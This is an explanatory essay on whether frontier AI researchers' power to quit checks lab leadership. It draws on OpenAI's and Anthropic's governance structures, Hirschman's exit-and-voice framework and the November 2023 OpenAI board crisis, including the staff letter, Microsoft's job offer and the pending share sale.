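# Can researchers' ability to quit check the leadership of a frontier AI lab?

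## What would it mean for the power to quit to check a lab's leaders?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few people can design and train these models, and labs compete hard to hire those who can, so a researcher who falls out with one employer can usually find another quickly. This gives researchers some power over a lab's leaders, who may have to drop a decision if enough researchers would quit over it. In the best-known case, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, then reversed its decision after almost all of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft.

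To check leaders, in the sense of "checks and balances", is to be able to stop or reverse their decisions. The power to quit works as a check only where it changes what leaders do, including when they expect resignations over a plan and so never propose it. Resignations alone are little evidence of a check, because a lab can be worse off for losing fifty researchers and still do exactly what it had planned.

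### Who can overrule whom

A lab's leaders are its executives and its board. The executives, meaning the chief executive and senior managers, run the lab day to day and decide what to train, when to release it and whom to hire. The board's directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary company, investors elect the directors as shareholders and can also refuse to put in more money. OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately depart from this pattern.

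OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole enterprise when Altman lost his job in 2023. A restructuring in October 2025 turned the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the Group and can replace directors at any time, although it held only 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

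Sources disagree about how far investors can bypass the Foundation. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported the view of Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, that only the nonprofit can appoint or remove the Group's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had fought the original plan, gives a different account of the company's filings, in which a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The campaigners' account is probably more reliable because it is more specific and cites the terms. Even on that account, only the Foundation can choose the replacements.

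The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. But the two boards consist largely of the same people, and Not For Private Gain worries that the power to dismiss directors would mean nothing if those people put the company first. The OpenAI Foundation has since given a seat to Paul Christiano, an adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, but he will be only a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

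Anthropic divides control differently. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, are to hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and has to work through the directors it elects. Outside investors have little say under this plan, and will still have little once most of the founders have gone and their special stock with them. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, an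 arrangement that companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers.

Executives and directors have distinct roles, but some people hold both. Altman sits on both of OpenAI's boards. Amodei is a director of Anthropic, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs its board.

Employees have the least say in both schemes. According to OpenAI's published account, they have no part in choosing directors beyond any votes their shares carry. Anthropic's plan includes a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, but this stock pays nothing, and Anthropic describes it as carrying votes "only on certain limited matters".

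### Power that no charter grants

Researchers still have influence, and it comes from the labour market. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) takes its definition of bargaining power from the study of labour disputes: the ability to make a failure to agree hurt the other side while avoiding or withstanding the harm to oneself. AI researchers did well on both counts. Their employers could not easily replace them or keep going with a skeleton crew, while the researchers had savings and could find similar pay elsewhere. In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and told them that individually they had a lot of power. But he was speaking about which companies to work with, not about how to overrule the head of one.

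The idea that leaving can discipline an organisation goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he described two ways people can respond when a firm they buy from or an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, by switching brands or resigning as members, which he called exit. Or they can stay and try to change it by complaining, petitioning or voting, which he called voice. The labour economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff later applied both concepts to the workplace, where exit means quitting the job.

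Exit and voice have opposite weaknesses. A resignation hurts the employer but doesn't reveal much by itself, since people leave jobs for all sorts of reasons. A petition explains exactly what is wrong, but managers can read it and carry on. Hirschman saw that each can supply what the other lacks. A complaint has more force when the people making it could leave, because managers who ignore it risk losing them. He also thought that very easy exit could reduce voice, a claim that Schoppa defends against more recent theorists in *Taking Voice Seriously*. Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is the attachment that keeps people inside and arguing for longer than self-interest would suggest.

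The power to quit may therefore have most of its effect when nobody quits. If leaders change a decision because staff threaten to leave, the staff stay, so counting resignations will capture the threats that failed but not the ones that worked.

### When a threat should work

Two conditions have to hold, one for the researcher and one for the leaders. Take the researcher first. Let O be the value of the best outside offer, and D the value to her of no longer serving a decision she rejects. Let S be the value of staying, counting salary, colleagues and the work itself, and F the equity she would forfeit by going. She leaves when

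O + D > S + F

Suppose, using invented figures, that the outside job is worth $4 million to the researcher over the next few years and her present one $3 million, and that she would forfeit $2 million in equity by leaving. Financially, she would be $1 million better off staying, so she leaves only if getting away from the decision she objects to is worth more than that to her. If her employer adds $1.5 million that she would lose by leaving, getting away has to be worth more than $2.5 million to her.

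D is the hardest term to measure. It is close to zero for some people and could be negative for a researcher who believes that her presence makes the lab safer, but it is not always negligible. Belfield cites a small 2019 survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. The sample was small and covered people working on all sorts of AI products, so it is weak evidence about frontier labs, where far more money is at stake, but it does suggest that some researchers act on such objections.

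Now the leaders. Let p be the probability, in their judgement, that the departures will go ahead, L the loss if they do, and C the cost of changing course. They give way when

p × L > C

If a walkout would cost the lab $500 million and the leaders put its probability at 30%, the expected loss is $150 million, and they should accept a delay that costs $100 million to prevent it. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is $50 million, and they should go ahead without the delay. Besides losing revenue, leaders who back down may lose authority and other employees who liked the original decision, and the calculation should include those losses too.

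The researchers' condition affects the leaders' through p. A threat to quit is credible when O + D exceeds S + F for enough of the people making it, because they would then have reason to carry it out if the leaders ignored it. The leaders can estimate most of these terms, since they know roughly what competitors pay and set F themselves, but they have to guess at D. A bluff can therefore succeed, and a sincere threat can fail because the leaders do not believe it.

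The terms also change with the number of people involved. If half the research staff left together, the company's shares could lose much of their value, which would shrink F for everyone still deciding. Staying also becomes less attractive once colleagues have gone. A group may therefore be able to make a credible threat to quit even if none of its members would quit alone.

Researchers have more power over a lab's leaders when they quit together. If twenty leave one by one over a year, managers can replace each one and reassign their work, and no single resignation justifies a change of policy. But if twenty people on the same team quit in the same week, they can stop a project. Belfield thought AI researchers were unusually well placed to act together because they shared a culture and went to the same conferences, but he doubted that a much larger field would stay as cohesive.

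Leaders must also know why people are leaving. Otherwise they cannot tell which concession would keep them, and may offer a pay rise to someone who objects on safety grounds. The law often favours the employer here. Belfield notes that technology companies widely use non-disclosure agreements, which limit what workers can say in public even after they have left. A researcher under such an agreement can still tell the chief executive why she is resigning, but colleagues, directors and outsiders will find it harder to learn the reason, which makes it harder for others to join her.

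Finally, the researchers who leave have to be hard to replace, or L is small no matter how many go. The estimates of the world's AI talent that Belfield collected before 2020 ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, mostly because they differed in whom they counted. The relevant number for a frontier lab is smaller still, since someone who has spent two years on a particular model knows things about it that no recruit does. High salaries are better evidence of scarcity than any headcount, but they show only that researchers as a group are scarce. The people who object to a decision may not be the ones who are hardest to replace.

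### The pay that holds researchers in place

F depends on how labs pay, and mainly on vesting, the schedule on which promised equity becomes the employee's own. Under a schedule common at American start-ups, nothing vests during the first year, a quarter vests at the end of it, and the rest vests in instalments over the next three years. A researcher who resigns after two years keeps half of the grant and normally loses the other half. Companies often make new grants as old ones vest, so F may never fall to zero. F also depends on the form of the equity. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met, while an option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and people who leave often have only a few months to find the money to buy. A large holding can consist almost entirely of options. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 9,497,900 shares for Krishna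 Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, of which he held 153,960 himself and the rest were options.

Even vested equity is hard to turn into cash while a company is private, because its shares don't trade on a stock exchange. One way to sell is a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from its staff at a set price, usually with rules on who may sell and how much. Until the sale closes, employees have a strong interest in avoiding anything that might disrupt it, since the buyers may withdraw or cut the price. Afterwards the sale can make quitting easier, because someone with several million dollars in the bank can better afford to resign on principle. In 2023 OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, which were claims on future profits and not ordinary shares, and a tender offer was how they could hope to turn them into cash. Once a company lists its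 shares, as Anthropic has applied to do, staff can sell on the market instead, generally after a waiting period of some months.

A retention grant is extra cash or equity that an employee keeps only by staying for a set time. Unlike ordinary vesting, which comes with the job, a retention grant usually goes to someone the company already employs and fears losing, often when a competitor is recruiting or the company is in turmoil. Some companies pay the cash at once and demand it back from anyone who leaves early, which has the same effect. In the symbols above, the grant raises F. A competitor can raise O in response by offering a make-whole payment, which is money or equity that replaces what the recruit forfeits. Even if managers offer retention grants only to fend off competitors and don't intend to silence anyone, the grants make it more expensive for researchers to leave over a matter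 of conscience.

### Restraining the executives or restraining the board

The two conditions can be met whether the decision was good or bad, and whoever made it. If executives plan to release a model that safety researchers think is dangerous, and the researchers' threat to leave makes the executives hold it back, the staff have restrained the people who run the lab. If directors dismiss a chief executive they consider unfit, and the staff's threat to leave makes them reinstate him, the threat has worked just as well, but it has restrained the people whose job was to restrain the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff directed their threat at the board.

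The threat of researchers quitting may also affect executives and directors differently. Executives who hold shares and answer for the next model lose directly when researchers leave. Directors with a duty to a mission should in principle care about departures only so far as they harm that mission, although a lab without researchers can hardly carry out its mission either. Giving staff formal votes would not necessarily determine whether they check the executives or the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On that reading, Anthropic's employees could use their votes to help the founders, who include the chief executive, overrule the body that elects most of the board.

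## How did the staff letter of November 2023 help to reverse the OpenAI board's decision?

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back late the following Tuesday. On the Monday, almost the entire staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The letter probably explains why the board gave way that week. But executives and investors had already been pressing for Altman's return since the weekend, and the directors held out for another day after most of the staff had signed.

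Much of what is known about the board's side comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified under oath in a deposition on 1 October 2025 and again at the trial in May 2026. He was not a neutral witness, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

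### The dismissal and the weekend talks

The board had six members before the dismissal. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a think tank on technology and security; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Sutskever had thought for at least a year that Altman should go. He told the lawyers he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left. When the three outside directors asked him for evidence, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo to the three directors as a disappearing email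 and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to shut the discussions down.

The four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that this pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. In public, the directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them.

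The secrecy left the directors with few allies. The memo named several people the board might want to speak to, but Sutskever could recall no discussion with the other directors about contacting them. He also had not foreseen the staff's reaction. In his deposition, he denied a newspaper report that he had expected employees to cheer, and said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Looking back, he called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

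Murati became interim chief executive on the Friday. The board had also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours. Three senior researchers then resigned too, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, along with Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. McCauley testified that she and other directors then heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her evidence is second-hand, but if the reports were right, many employees heard Altman's side before the board had given its own.

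The executives also opposed the board. At a meeting with the directors, they warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later retelling, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the executive team would quit. The directors did not resign, and on Sunday the executives were still at work and negotiating.

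By Saturday the directors had agreed in principle to step down and let Altman return, according to press reports at the time, but they missed the deadline. They were also looking for alternatives. Sutskever recalled a board call that weekend about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. He did not know which side had approached the other. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and found the other directors "a lot more supportive", but the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The board also reportedly approached two technology executives about senior posts, and both declined.

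On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. Murati and two other senior executives were pressing for a new board, and Altman wanted the directors who had dismissed him to resign. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati, who had been planning to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

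Shear tried to reassure the company that its business would continue. He wrote that he was "not crazy enough to take this job" without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models (Fortune, 2023), and he promised to investigate the dismissal. But by then Nadella had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, and dozens of OpenAI employees had reportedly said they were resigning. Pressure from executives and investors had nearly made the directors give in on Saturday, but it had failed by Sunday night.

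### The letter of 20 November

The employees addressed their letter to the four remaining directors, and part of it recounted the weekend from the executives' side. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reprinted passages in which the employees wrote that the leadership team had proposed, as "the most stabilizing path forward", that the directors resign in favour of a qualified board. They objected that the board had instead replaced Murati within two days of its first decision. They also repeated Toner's remark about the company's destruction, which made her reply in a private meeting part of the public case against her.

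The signatories demanded that all the current directors resign after appointing "two new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Hurd, a former congressman, had recently left OpenAI's board. The demands would have both restored Altman and changed who oversaw him.

The threat to resign was less definite than most summaries suggest. According to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary". Two sentences later they added: "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". The Guardian also quoted both phrases. The first statement commits nobody to leaving, and although the second is firmer,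 "imminently" is not a date and the signatories had just said only that they "may" take this step.

This vagueness probably helped the letter to spread. An employee who wanted Altman back but did not want to work at Microsoft could sign it without promising to move. The directors also learned less from each signature, which showed that an employee opposed the board but not that she had decided to quit. But the letter did make moving to Microsoft look like a real option, by reporting the company's assurance that it had jobs for everyone.

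The number of signatures rose throughout Monday. Early reports gave more than 500, out of a staff that Fortune (2023) put at 700. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* later reported more than 700 out of roughly 770, and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 out of about 770. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave the highest figure, 747 out of 770 by the end of the day. Some other accounts give 745, but either figure is about 97% of the staff.

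These counts cover the whole company, including sales, operations and other staff who would have been easier to replace than researchers. But if 747 of 770 people signed, nearly all the researchers must have done so, even if the 23 who did not sign were all researchers. The directors could not hope to keep the lab running with the few who had not signed.

Two signatures stood out, Murati's and Sutskever's. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and in recorded testimony played at the trial she still described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier. He posted an apology the day he signed and promised to do everything he could "to reunite the company".

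Toner sharply criticized Murati's role. The Verge Today (2026) reported from the trial that Murati had told the board she did not want to be interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the dismissal, but said she "seemed totally uninterested" in doing so. Toner had good reason to want others to share the blame. If she was right, however, many employees signed the letter without knowing that one of their most senior colleagues had helped to make the case against Altman.

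Altman knew of the employees' letter before it went to the board. In text messages with Murati, he asked whether it was time to send it, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter". The exchange shows that he was involved in deciding when to use the letter, so the protest was not wholly independent of him. It does not show that he organised the letter, and hundreds of people had their own reasons to sign. Toner later claimed that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. That fear could have led some people to sign even though they were not ready to quit.

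### Why the directors gave way

Nobody outside the board had the legal power to overrule it. According to California Insider, Altman confirmed at the trial that the outgoing directors had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed the new board. Anyone who wanted him back therefore had to persuade the directors to reverse their decision.

Sutskever gave the clearest explanation for changing sides. According to CTech, he testified, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." His stated reason was fear for OpenAI, not a decision that he had been wrong about Altman's honesty.

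At the trial, Sutskever also used the phrase "Hail Mary", an American football term for a long pass thrown in desperation. Piedmont Exedra and Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* took the phrase to describe his decision to support Altman's return, while ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* connected it with the dismissal. The first reading has more support and fits better with his fear that the company was about to collapse. If it is right, Sutskever saw reinstatement as a last resort.

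Sutskever may also have been thinking about money. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put his stake in OpenAI at about $5 billion in November 2025. But when the lawyers asked whether he had worried on the Saturday after the dismissal about losing his equity, he said he had not.

Sutskever's change of mind was not enough to bring Altman back. A majority of the four remaining directors was three, so at least two of D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley also had to agree. The Irish Times reported that all three were still refusing on Monday evening despite the 747 signatures, although an internal memo described "intense discussions" about reuniting the company. The agreement came about a day later.

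It is less clear what moved those three. On the Friday, Sutskever, at least, had put p, the probability of a walkout, close to zero. By Monday night no director could reasonably do so, even though the threat was loosely worded. The dispute with the executives had been about L, the loss a walkout would cause. A board that cares about profits loses heavily if the company collapses, but Toner had told the executives that a collapse could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that the answer in November 2023 was "definitely 'No'".

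The directors had also run out of alternatives. Anthropic had not agreed to a merger. Shear had become interim CEO on Sunday night, and by Monday evening almost all of his employees were threatening to leave. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the directors would still have controlled the nonprofit, but they could hardly have steered the researchers' work.

The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the other pressure on the board, but the order of events helps. Investors wanted Altman back from the start, and several lobbied for his return over the weekend. Fortune (2023) described investors "led by Microsoft" as pushing for both his return and the new board. But OpenAI's investors could not remove the nonprofit's directors, and their efforts had not prevented Shear's appointment. The executives had also failed to prevent it, although they had already told the board that the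 company would be destroyed. The directors could dismiss that prediction as a negotiating tactic at the time, but this became much harder after 747 people had signed the letter.

Microsoft's effect on the decision is harder to separate from the letter's. Its announcement came only hours before the letter, and without its job offer the employees would have had no obvious place to go together. Microsoft therefore put pressure on the board both as an investor and as the company the staff threatened to join. The letter and the job offer would each have been weaker alone. The South China Morning Post reported that Microsoft had signalled it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI, so it was not insisting on keeping him for itself.

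Customers also had reason to be nervous, because a business that depends on OpenAI's models needs someone to maintain them. But that worry came largely from the prospect of the staff leaving, so it would have added to the letter's force rather than been a separate pressure.

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* summarises the episode as Altman returning "after employees protested". The order is right, but this summary omits the Saturday when the directors nearly gave in without any letter. Most likely, executives and investors first made Altman's return a serious possibility, and the staff's threat then made it too damaging for the directors to keep refusing. Without the letter, he might still have returned, but probably later and on terms less favourable to him.

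### What each side obtained

The staff got most of what they had asked for. Altman became chief executive again, and Brockman returned with him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Taylor joined it as chairman, along with Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary. The staff had suggested Taylor in their letter, but he was also reportedly on a list of possible directors that investors drew up over the weekend, so his appointment cannot be attributed to the staff alone. Hurd, whom the staff had also suggested, did not get a seat.

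The directors won some concessions. D'Angelo, one of the four who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat, although the signatories had demanded that every director resign. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. These terms made it easier for the directors to give way, because Altman would return under a board that he did not sit on and that would examine their complaints about him.

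At the end of November, Taylor (2023) announced that the new board would focus on stabilising the company, finding more directors and improving "governance procedures". He said he intended to step away once the transition was over. According to The Mendocino Voice, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

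A special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to run the investigation. The lawyers interviewed Sutskever, who said in his deposition that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity. In March 2024 the company announced that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which left open whether the charges were true. OpenAI released no written report, though many employees and executives had expected one. Altman later said that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved in the process disputed this.

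Altman rejoined the board the same month, together with three new directors. His absence, the most visible concession the old board had won, had lasted less than four months. Taylor was still chair of the nonprofit when he testified in May 2026.

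## Would the staff really have left, and how much did the pending share sale matter?

Many of OpenAI's researchers would probably have left if the directors had refused to bring Altman back, though fewer than the 747 who signed the letter, and not all for Microsoft. Most wanted to stay, with Altman back and the company's value intact. A sale of staff shares, due to close within weeks, gave them another reason to want him back quickly. But the sale covered only a small part of what the staff owned, and they would probably have protested without it.

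Nobody can check directly whether the staff would have left, because the board gave way before employees had to decide. The evidence comes from Microsoft's plans, what employees said afterwards, and what they stood to gain or lose.

### What Microsoft offered

According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, Murati phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired. Scott wrote in an email to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. So the first threats to leave seem to have come before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job.

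On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8:25 that evening he sent a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, describing a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence. The lawyers had finished the papers and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and, Smith wrote, "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk". Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft had already established the subsidiary by the morning after the dismissal, but Smith's message shows that the papers still had not been filed that evening.

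Microsoft's cost estimate is better evidence that it took the plan seriously than the unfiled papers, which committed it to very little. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of 770 employees. That is nearly twice Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI, which was about $13 billion.

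Accounts differ on what the $25 billion would have paid for. GeekWire described it as enough to match the employees' pay and their unvested equity. Gulf News reported that Microsoft would have acquired the equity stakes of everyone who moved, and attributed the estimate to one of the co-founders. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft would have matched salaries, stock packages and "equity expectations". The difference would have mattered a great deal to anyone deciding whether to go, because an employee compensated only for her unvested equity, rather than her whole stake, would still hold vested units in a company that had just lost its staff.

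Microsoft's $25 billion estimate seems too large to have covered only ordinary unvested grants. Sohail, in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, put a typical equity package at $2 million over four years. For 770 people, that comes to $1.5 billion, and even if the packages had tripled in value, the total would be under $5 billion. Most of the $25 billion must therefore have been for much larger holdings. Brockman's stake, for example, was worth $30 billion in 2026, when the company's valuation was about $850 billion. If he owned the same fraction in 2023, his stake was worth about $3 billion then, or an eighth of Microsoft's estimate. The average of $32 million per person is thus not a reliable measure of what a typical researcher could have expected.

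In his deposition, Nadella called the plan "definitely not my preferred thing" and said the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join Microsoft's competitors. At the trial he said he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI, Musk's AI company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

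Nadella's public position at the time fits this. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) said on the Sunday that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. He announced Altman's move to Microsoft in the same post. The Decoder (2023) reported soon afterwards that Microsoft was open to either outcome and had begun to bring OpenAI employees on board, though Nadella would not say what that involved. Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to honour its offer if the staff left, but no reason to encourage them to leave.

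The best evidence of how the offer looked to the directors comes from Toner, one of the three who were still refusing to reinstate Altman after most of the staff had signed. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported her testimony that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats that they would leave ...". It also gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. In the terms used earlier, she was saying that the offer raised p, the directors' estimate of the probability of a walkout.

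Toner was speaking two and a half years later, and it is more comfortable to explain a retreat by pressure from a giant company than by having misjudged one's own staff. The documents also call for some caution, since GeekWire notes that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. A jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether the staff would have left. Still, Toner's account fits the order of events. On Sunday the directors knew that people were resigning and still refused to bring Altman back, and they relented two days after Microsoft made its offer.

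Fortune (2023) had reached much the same conclusion within days of Altman's return, writing that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis and that Nadella had forced the board to act by offering a blanket job guarantee. Nadella, however, told the court he had been trying to help the board "get control of their own employees", because a mass departure would hurt both companies. He may well have meant it, but guaranteeing a job to everyone who left could only make it harder for the board to keep them.

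### How much of the threat was a bluff?

In December 2023 Business Insider interviewed current and former OpenAI employees about the letter, and several said they had never wanted to work for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes a former employee, still in touch with the staff, who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". A current employee called Microsoft "the biggest and slowest" of the major technology companies. Others had left large corporations to join OpenAI and did not want to go back to one.

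They also doubted Microsoft's promise to match everyone's pay. According to Sohail's summary of the same interviews, the promise was only verbal and not legally binding. One employee thought Microsoft was unlikely to pay people for the equity they lost by moving. They had some reason for doubt, since Microsoft had laid off more than 10,000 people that year and frozen salaries, and hundreds of its employees were reportedly furious that it would now match the pay of several hundred newcomers.

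The $25 billion estimate suggests that Microsoft's managers had at least worked out what replacing the equity would cost. But the figure came out only through the lawsuit, long after November 2023, when the staff had to judge the offer from a general assurance with no terms. The offer was therefore probably more solid than many of them believed.

A researcher who did not want to join Microsoft might still have been ready to leave OpenAI. DailyAI reported that employees were prepared to act on the threat but intended to look for work at other AI start-ups. That was hardly better for the directors, since the lab would lose its researchers either way. But the departures would probably have been slower, because people who find their own jobs leave over weeks or months, and the board could have used that time to win some of them back.

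Other employers were also interested in OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, promised to match the "full cash & equity" of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned, Fortune (2023) reported. InformationWeek's *Weekend OpenAI Drama Ends with Huge Microsoft Power Play* quoted an industry analyst, Patrick Moorhead, who expected Amazon, Google and Facebook to try to recruit them too. These rivals made Microsoft's promise easier to believe, because researchers disappointed by its terms could go elsewhere. But Benioff's main offer covered only researchers who had already resigned, so Microsoft's offer to everyone mattered to staff in sales or operations, whom competitors were not trying to recruit.

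Benioff made a separate offer to any OpenAI employee on a US visa whose status the upheaval might affect. Many foreign workers at American technology companies can stay in the country only while an employer sponsors them. Many hold H-1B visas, which usually give workers who lose their jobs up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave. Resigning in protest with no job lined up was therefore much riskier for them than for their American colleagues. Staying at a company that might collapse was risky too. An offer from a large employer that could sponsor them reduced both risks, and probably made some people willing to sign who otherwise wouldn't have.

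The "bluff" remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came from someone who no longer worked at OpenAI and was describing other people's intentions after those people had won. Employees who never had to choose could easily decide in December that they would not have left. By contrast, Brockman, Pachocki and two other senior researchers did resign on the Friday, before Microsoft had made them any public offer.

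The threat could be serious even if only some of the 747 signatories were prepared to leave. If a third of the company, about 250 people, had left, including most of the senior researchers, OpenAI would have struggled to train another model. The directors could have believed that most of the signatories were bluffing and still concluded that refusing their demands would ruin the lab.

### The sale that was about to close

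When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was running a tender offer in which investors led by Thrive Capital would buy profit participation units from employees at a company valuation of $86 billion. Employees could reportedly sell up to about $1 billion worth in total. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December, that the investors had not yet wired the money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

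The outlook for the share sale changed with Altman's chances of returning. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they no longer expected the deal to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. By Saturday night, when the staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back, the sale appeared safe again. Talks on their return failed the next day, and the sale did not close until February 2024, about two months late.

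Some employees had already had a chance to sell before the pending sale. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, described an earlier tender offer, which OpenAI began to arrange alongside the talks that led to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. Staff who joined too late for that offer had probably never sold any of their units.

A billion dollars divided among 770 employees is $1.3 million each, and the real average was lower because former employees could sell as well. That is a lot of money to most people, even those earning $300,000 a year. But the whole billion was only 4% of the $25 billion that Microsoft thought it might have to spend on the staff. If that estimate mainly reflected their equity, nearly all of what they owned would have stayed in OpenAI after the sale.

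The sale also mattered because it put a price on the units the staff kept. Those units weren't traded on any exchange, so the best evidence of their value was what Thrive would pay for one. If Thrive withdrew, an employee would lose the cash from the sale and have little reason to think her remaining units were worth nearly as much. She could reasonably fear both losses at once, because the same loss of leaders and researchers that made the investors withdraw would also reduce the company's future profits.

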